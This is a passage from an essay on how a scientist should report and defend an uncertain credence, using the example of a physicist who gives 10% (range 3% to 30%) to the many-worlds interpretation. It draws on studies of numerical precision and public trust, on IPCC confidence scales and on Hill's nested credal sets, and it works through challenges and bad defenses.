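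Experts may react to precision differently from amateurs. The Association for Psychological Science's *$384,961.42 for a House?* reports research on house prices in which amateurs thought a seller who named a very precise price must be competent. Experts were impressed only up to about five precise digits, and beyond that they thought less of the seller. So if the physicist says "10.3%", she might impress the journalist but annoy her colleagues.

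Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, found that precise numbers influence people more than round ones only when they come from a human communicator and are relevant to the task. This suggests that listeners treat precision as part of what the speaker means to tell them. If so, a speaker who says her figure is a guess should be able to correct the impression that she knows it precisely, though a newspaper may print the figure without the explanation. The physicist can avoid most of the problem by saying "10%", which is both round and her actual credence.

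### Ranges and trust

Scientists sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. One group also saw "range between 10% and 34%". Another also read that there was "some uncertainty" and the percentage "could be somewhat higher or lower".

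The numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it, while the vague sentence lowered trust in both. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, also found that a numerical range made little difference to trust, for both current figures and forecasts of deaths. An earlier paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found across five experiments that trust fell slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

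This is encouraging for the physicist, but some listeners may wrongly think that her range of 3% to 30% was measured, like the range for hospital care.

People also interpret ranges differently. According to Dhami and Mandel, some readers assume that the middle is most probable, some treat every value as equally probable, and a few think the ends are most probable. Some take the upper end to be the correct value. Saraga holds that even an unexplained range is better than none. That may be true for measurements, where people expect a margin of error, but the physicist's range could mean so many things that she should always explain it.

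### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

An IPCC report states with "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. Like the physicist, the climate scientists are giving a probability for a claim that is already either true or false. The confidence rating describes the support for that probability.

In principle, the two scales are independent. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In practice, people mix them up. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 report in which US intelligence agencies explained their probability words but used none of them in the main judgments. The agencies instead reported "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" that Russia had tried to influence the 2016 election in particular ways, so readers had to take these as statements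 of probability.

The physicist's whole range of 3% to 30% falls within the IPCC's "unlikely". If she said "unlikely (low confidence)", many people would probably think she meant low confidence in many-worlds and had said the same thing twice. She would be clearer if she said "10%, but the evidence for any particular figure is weak".

#### Hill's nested ranges

Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, gives a theory of what the second scale measures. This kind of confidence is similar to resilience. For example, a probability of one half for drawing a black ball from an urn warrants much more confidence after a million draws than after two.

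Hill represents a person's opinion with a series of credal sets, each inside the next. The smallest set contains the precise judgments that the person holds with little confidence. Larger sets contain vaguer judgments that she holds with more confidence. The physicist's opinion about many-worlds might look like this (the outer range is invented).

| Confidence | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Low | Exactly 10% |
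| Medium | 3% to 30% |
| High | 0.1% to 60% |

She doesn't have to choose between "10%" and "3% to 30%", because she holds both judgments with different amounts of confidence.

Hill connects this to action with a maxim that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence someone needs in a belief before relying on it. Suppose an oracle will settle whether many-worlds is true, and the physicist judges bets by their lowest expected value. For a ticket that pays $1 if many-worlds is true, she might rely on her low-confidence judgment and pay up to 10 cents. For a ticket that pays $10 million, she might rely only on the medium-confidence range and pay up to $300,000, instead of the $1 million that her low-confidence judgment would support.

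A defender of precise credences can object that ten million small tickets would cost the buyer $1 million and pay exactly what the large ticket pays, so it seems odd for her to accept each small ticket and refuse the large one. Hill could reply that buying ten million tickets is itself a high-stakes decision. This is plausible if the buyer knows how many tickets people will offer her, but less so if the offers come one at a time and she doesn't know when they will stop.

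Hill's framework also separates two reasons for giving a wide range, which an ordinary credal set used for decisions can mix together. Someone might have little evidence, or she might be cautious about relying on weak evidence. On Hill's approach, scientists report the whole series of sets, and the people making the decision choose how much confidence they require. The hospital's managers would then decide whether to act on 10% or on 3% to 30%, since the physicist has no special authority over how cautious a hospital should be.

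To check that two people mean the same thing by "medium confidence", Hill suggests comparing their confidence with a standard case. An urn holds 20 balls, each red or blue, and half the draws so far have been red. After 100 draws, people should be more confident than after ten that the probability of red on the next draw is at least 40%, so each person can name the number of draws that matches their confidence in some other judgment. The physicist could try this, but the arguments about many-worlds don't come in countable units like draws, so her number would be another judgment that she might find hard to defend.

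### A model report

A good report on many-worlds should let a colleague see what to disagree with. The physicist might write the following (the new figures are again invented).

> My credence in the many-worlds interpretation is 10%. By this I mean the claim that, in the actual world, the wavefunction of the universe is real, never collapses and needs nothing added to it, so that every possible result of a measurement occurs. If another theory replaces quantum mechanics, I will count many-worlds as true only if the new theory keeps the worlds. I give 25% to Copenhagen, 20% to epistemic approaches, 10% to Bohmian mechanics, 5% to spontaneous collapse, and the other 30% to other ideas and the possibility that there is no fact of the matter. My range for many-worlds is 3% to 30%, because my credence would rise to about 30% if I became convinced that it can account for the Born rule and fall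 to about 3% if I became convinced that it can't. I think there is a 25% chance that it can, and one chance in three that a year's study would settle this for me. These numbers don't come from the data alone, since many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics make the same predictions. I favor many-worlds over Bohmian mechanics by 3 to 1 because it adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation, but I count its trouble with the Born rule against it by the same factor, which leaves the two even. I give epistemic approaches twice as much because they don't require me to believe in worlds that I can't observe. A confirmed signal of spontaneous collapse would reduce my credence in many-worlds to 0, while ruling out spontaneous collapse would raise it only to about 10.5%. No experiment by itself could raise it above 25%.

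In conversation she could shorten this to "I'd say about 10%, but 30% if many-worlds can explain quantum probabilities and 3% if it can't." That is hardly longer than her original answer, and it explains the range.

If her credence is imprecise, she should say so, because the range then means something else. She could write that she accepts every way of weighing the arguments that gives a credence between 3% and 30%, and that 10% is only the figure she would use if she had to choose one.

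### Five challenges

#### "You can't test it"

This is partly true, and the physicist can say which part. She gives 0.90 to the alternatives, including 0.05 to a theory that experiments are testing now and 0.30 to views that no experiment could ever distinguish from many-worlds. She can add that a credence isn't a bet, so it can have meaning even if the question is never settled.

All this defends her right to have an opinion, but the colleague who says 60% could give the same answer. To defend 10% in particular, she has to appeal to simplicity and the other considerations behind her prior, and no experiment can show that she has weighed those correctly.

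#### "You made the number up"

She did, in the sense that no data or formula produced it. But she can show how it responds to reasons. If a critic persuaded her that many-worlds has a 50% chance of accounting for the Born rule, instead of 25%, her credence would become

0.50 × 0.31 + 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.17

If the chance were only 10%, her credence would be about 0.06. A critic who prefers to say "very unlikely" is also judging the probability, but without stating how large it is.

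The critic can then ask why she would stop at 31% if the Born rule were no longer a problem. She can mention the rivals that would remain, but eventually she will reach a number she can't derive from anything else. She should admit this. It means she can't defend 10% against 8%, though she may still have good reasons to reject 1% or 60%.

#### "Why not zero?"

She can reply that no evidence could raise a credence of 0. A sharper critic will then suggest one in a million, which avoids that problem, so she needs another reply.

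She can ask what makes many-worlds so improbable. If the answer is that it sounds absurd, she can point out that DeBrota and List's theorem shows every interpretation has to reject something that seems obviously true. Many-worlds also fits the observations with very little added machinery, if its supporters are right about the Born rule. These are reasons to take it far more seriously than an arbitrary idea that nobody can rule out. They don't require anyone to go as high as 10%, and a critic who says 2% and gives reasons may be just as sensible as she is.

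#### "Why not suspend judgment?"

She might reply that she does suspend judgment. On some accounts, a person with a credence of 0.10 can do so, for instance if she has put off making up her mind until she has studied the Born rule. The number also indicates how she leans in the meantime, which matters if she has to make a decision, such as whether to buy the generator.

This reply fails if suspending judgment requires a credence near the middle of the scale, or no credence at all. She would then have to admit that she isn't neutral, because she thinks many-worlds is probably false. If she can't give any reason for preferring 10% to 40%, the challenge succeeds, and she should give a much wider range or tell the journalist that she has no opinion worth reporting.

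#### "Your range makes you unfalsifiable"

If she says only "3% to 30%", the critic has a point, because nobody can tell what would show that she was wrong. In the model report, however, she says in advance what would change her credence. Her colleagues can hold her to that if detectors find spontaneous collapse and she still gives many-worlds 10%, or if she comes to accept an account of the Born rule and her credence doesn't rise.

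She has also given a one-in-three chance that a year's study will settle the question for her. People can check forecasts of this kind if she makes enough of them.

These checks test whether she keeps her word and how well she predicts her own opinions, but they can't show whether many-worlds is true. They also leave a loophole, because she decides whether an account of the Born rule is satisfactory. She can narrow it by writing down beforehand which objections the account must answer, such as Adlam and Barandes's argument that many-worlds supporters can't infer the rule from past results.

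### Three bad defenses

If a colleague asks the physicist why anyone should be as confident as she is, replying "It's just my credence, so it can't be wrong" doesn't answer the question. That reply only reports how confident she feels. She is the best judge of that, but a physicist who puts 0.98 on Bohmian mechanics could say the same thing. She also can't defend her number by pointing out that her credences add up to 1, because the other physicist's do too.

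She might also change the claim. Suppose a critic says that countless unobservable worlds are hard to believe in, and she answers that many-worlds "really just means" that the wavefunction is real and never collapses. Her credence in that claim is at least 0.20, because Bohmian mechanics entails it too. If she weakens the claim further and says that many-worlds only has to make the right predictions, her credence is at least 0.40. These weaker claims are easier to defend, but defending them doesn't support the claim that the worlds exist. If she later returns to that claim, she still hasn't answered the critic. This is why the model report begins by stating exactly which claim she gives 10%.

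A third temptation is to quote whichever end of the range suits the argument. When she applies for a grant to study many-worlds, she writes that its probability "could be as high as 30%". When a colleague complains that she takes a bizarre idea too seriously, she says that it "could be as low as 3%". Each statement sounds modest, but together they let her avoid every objection. If she set prices for bets this way, she would lose money. Someone could sell her a ticket that pays $100 if many-worlds is true for $30 in the morning and buy it back for $3 in the afternoon. She would lose $27 without having learned anything new about physics.

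She can use 10% in both conversations, or give the whole range in both. If she has a reason to treat them differently, such as higher stakes in one, she should state it before she knows which end of the range would help her.
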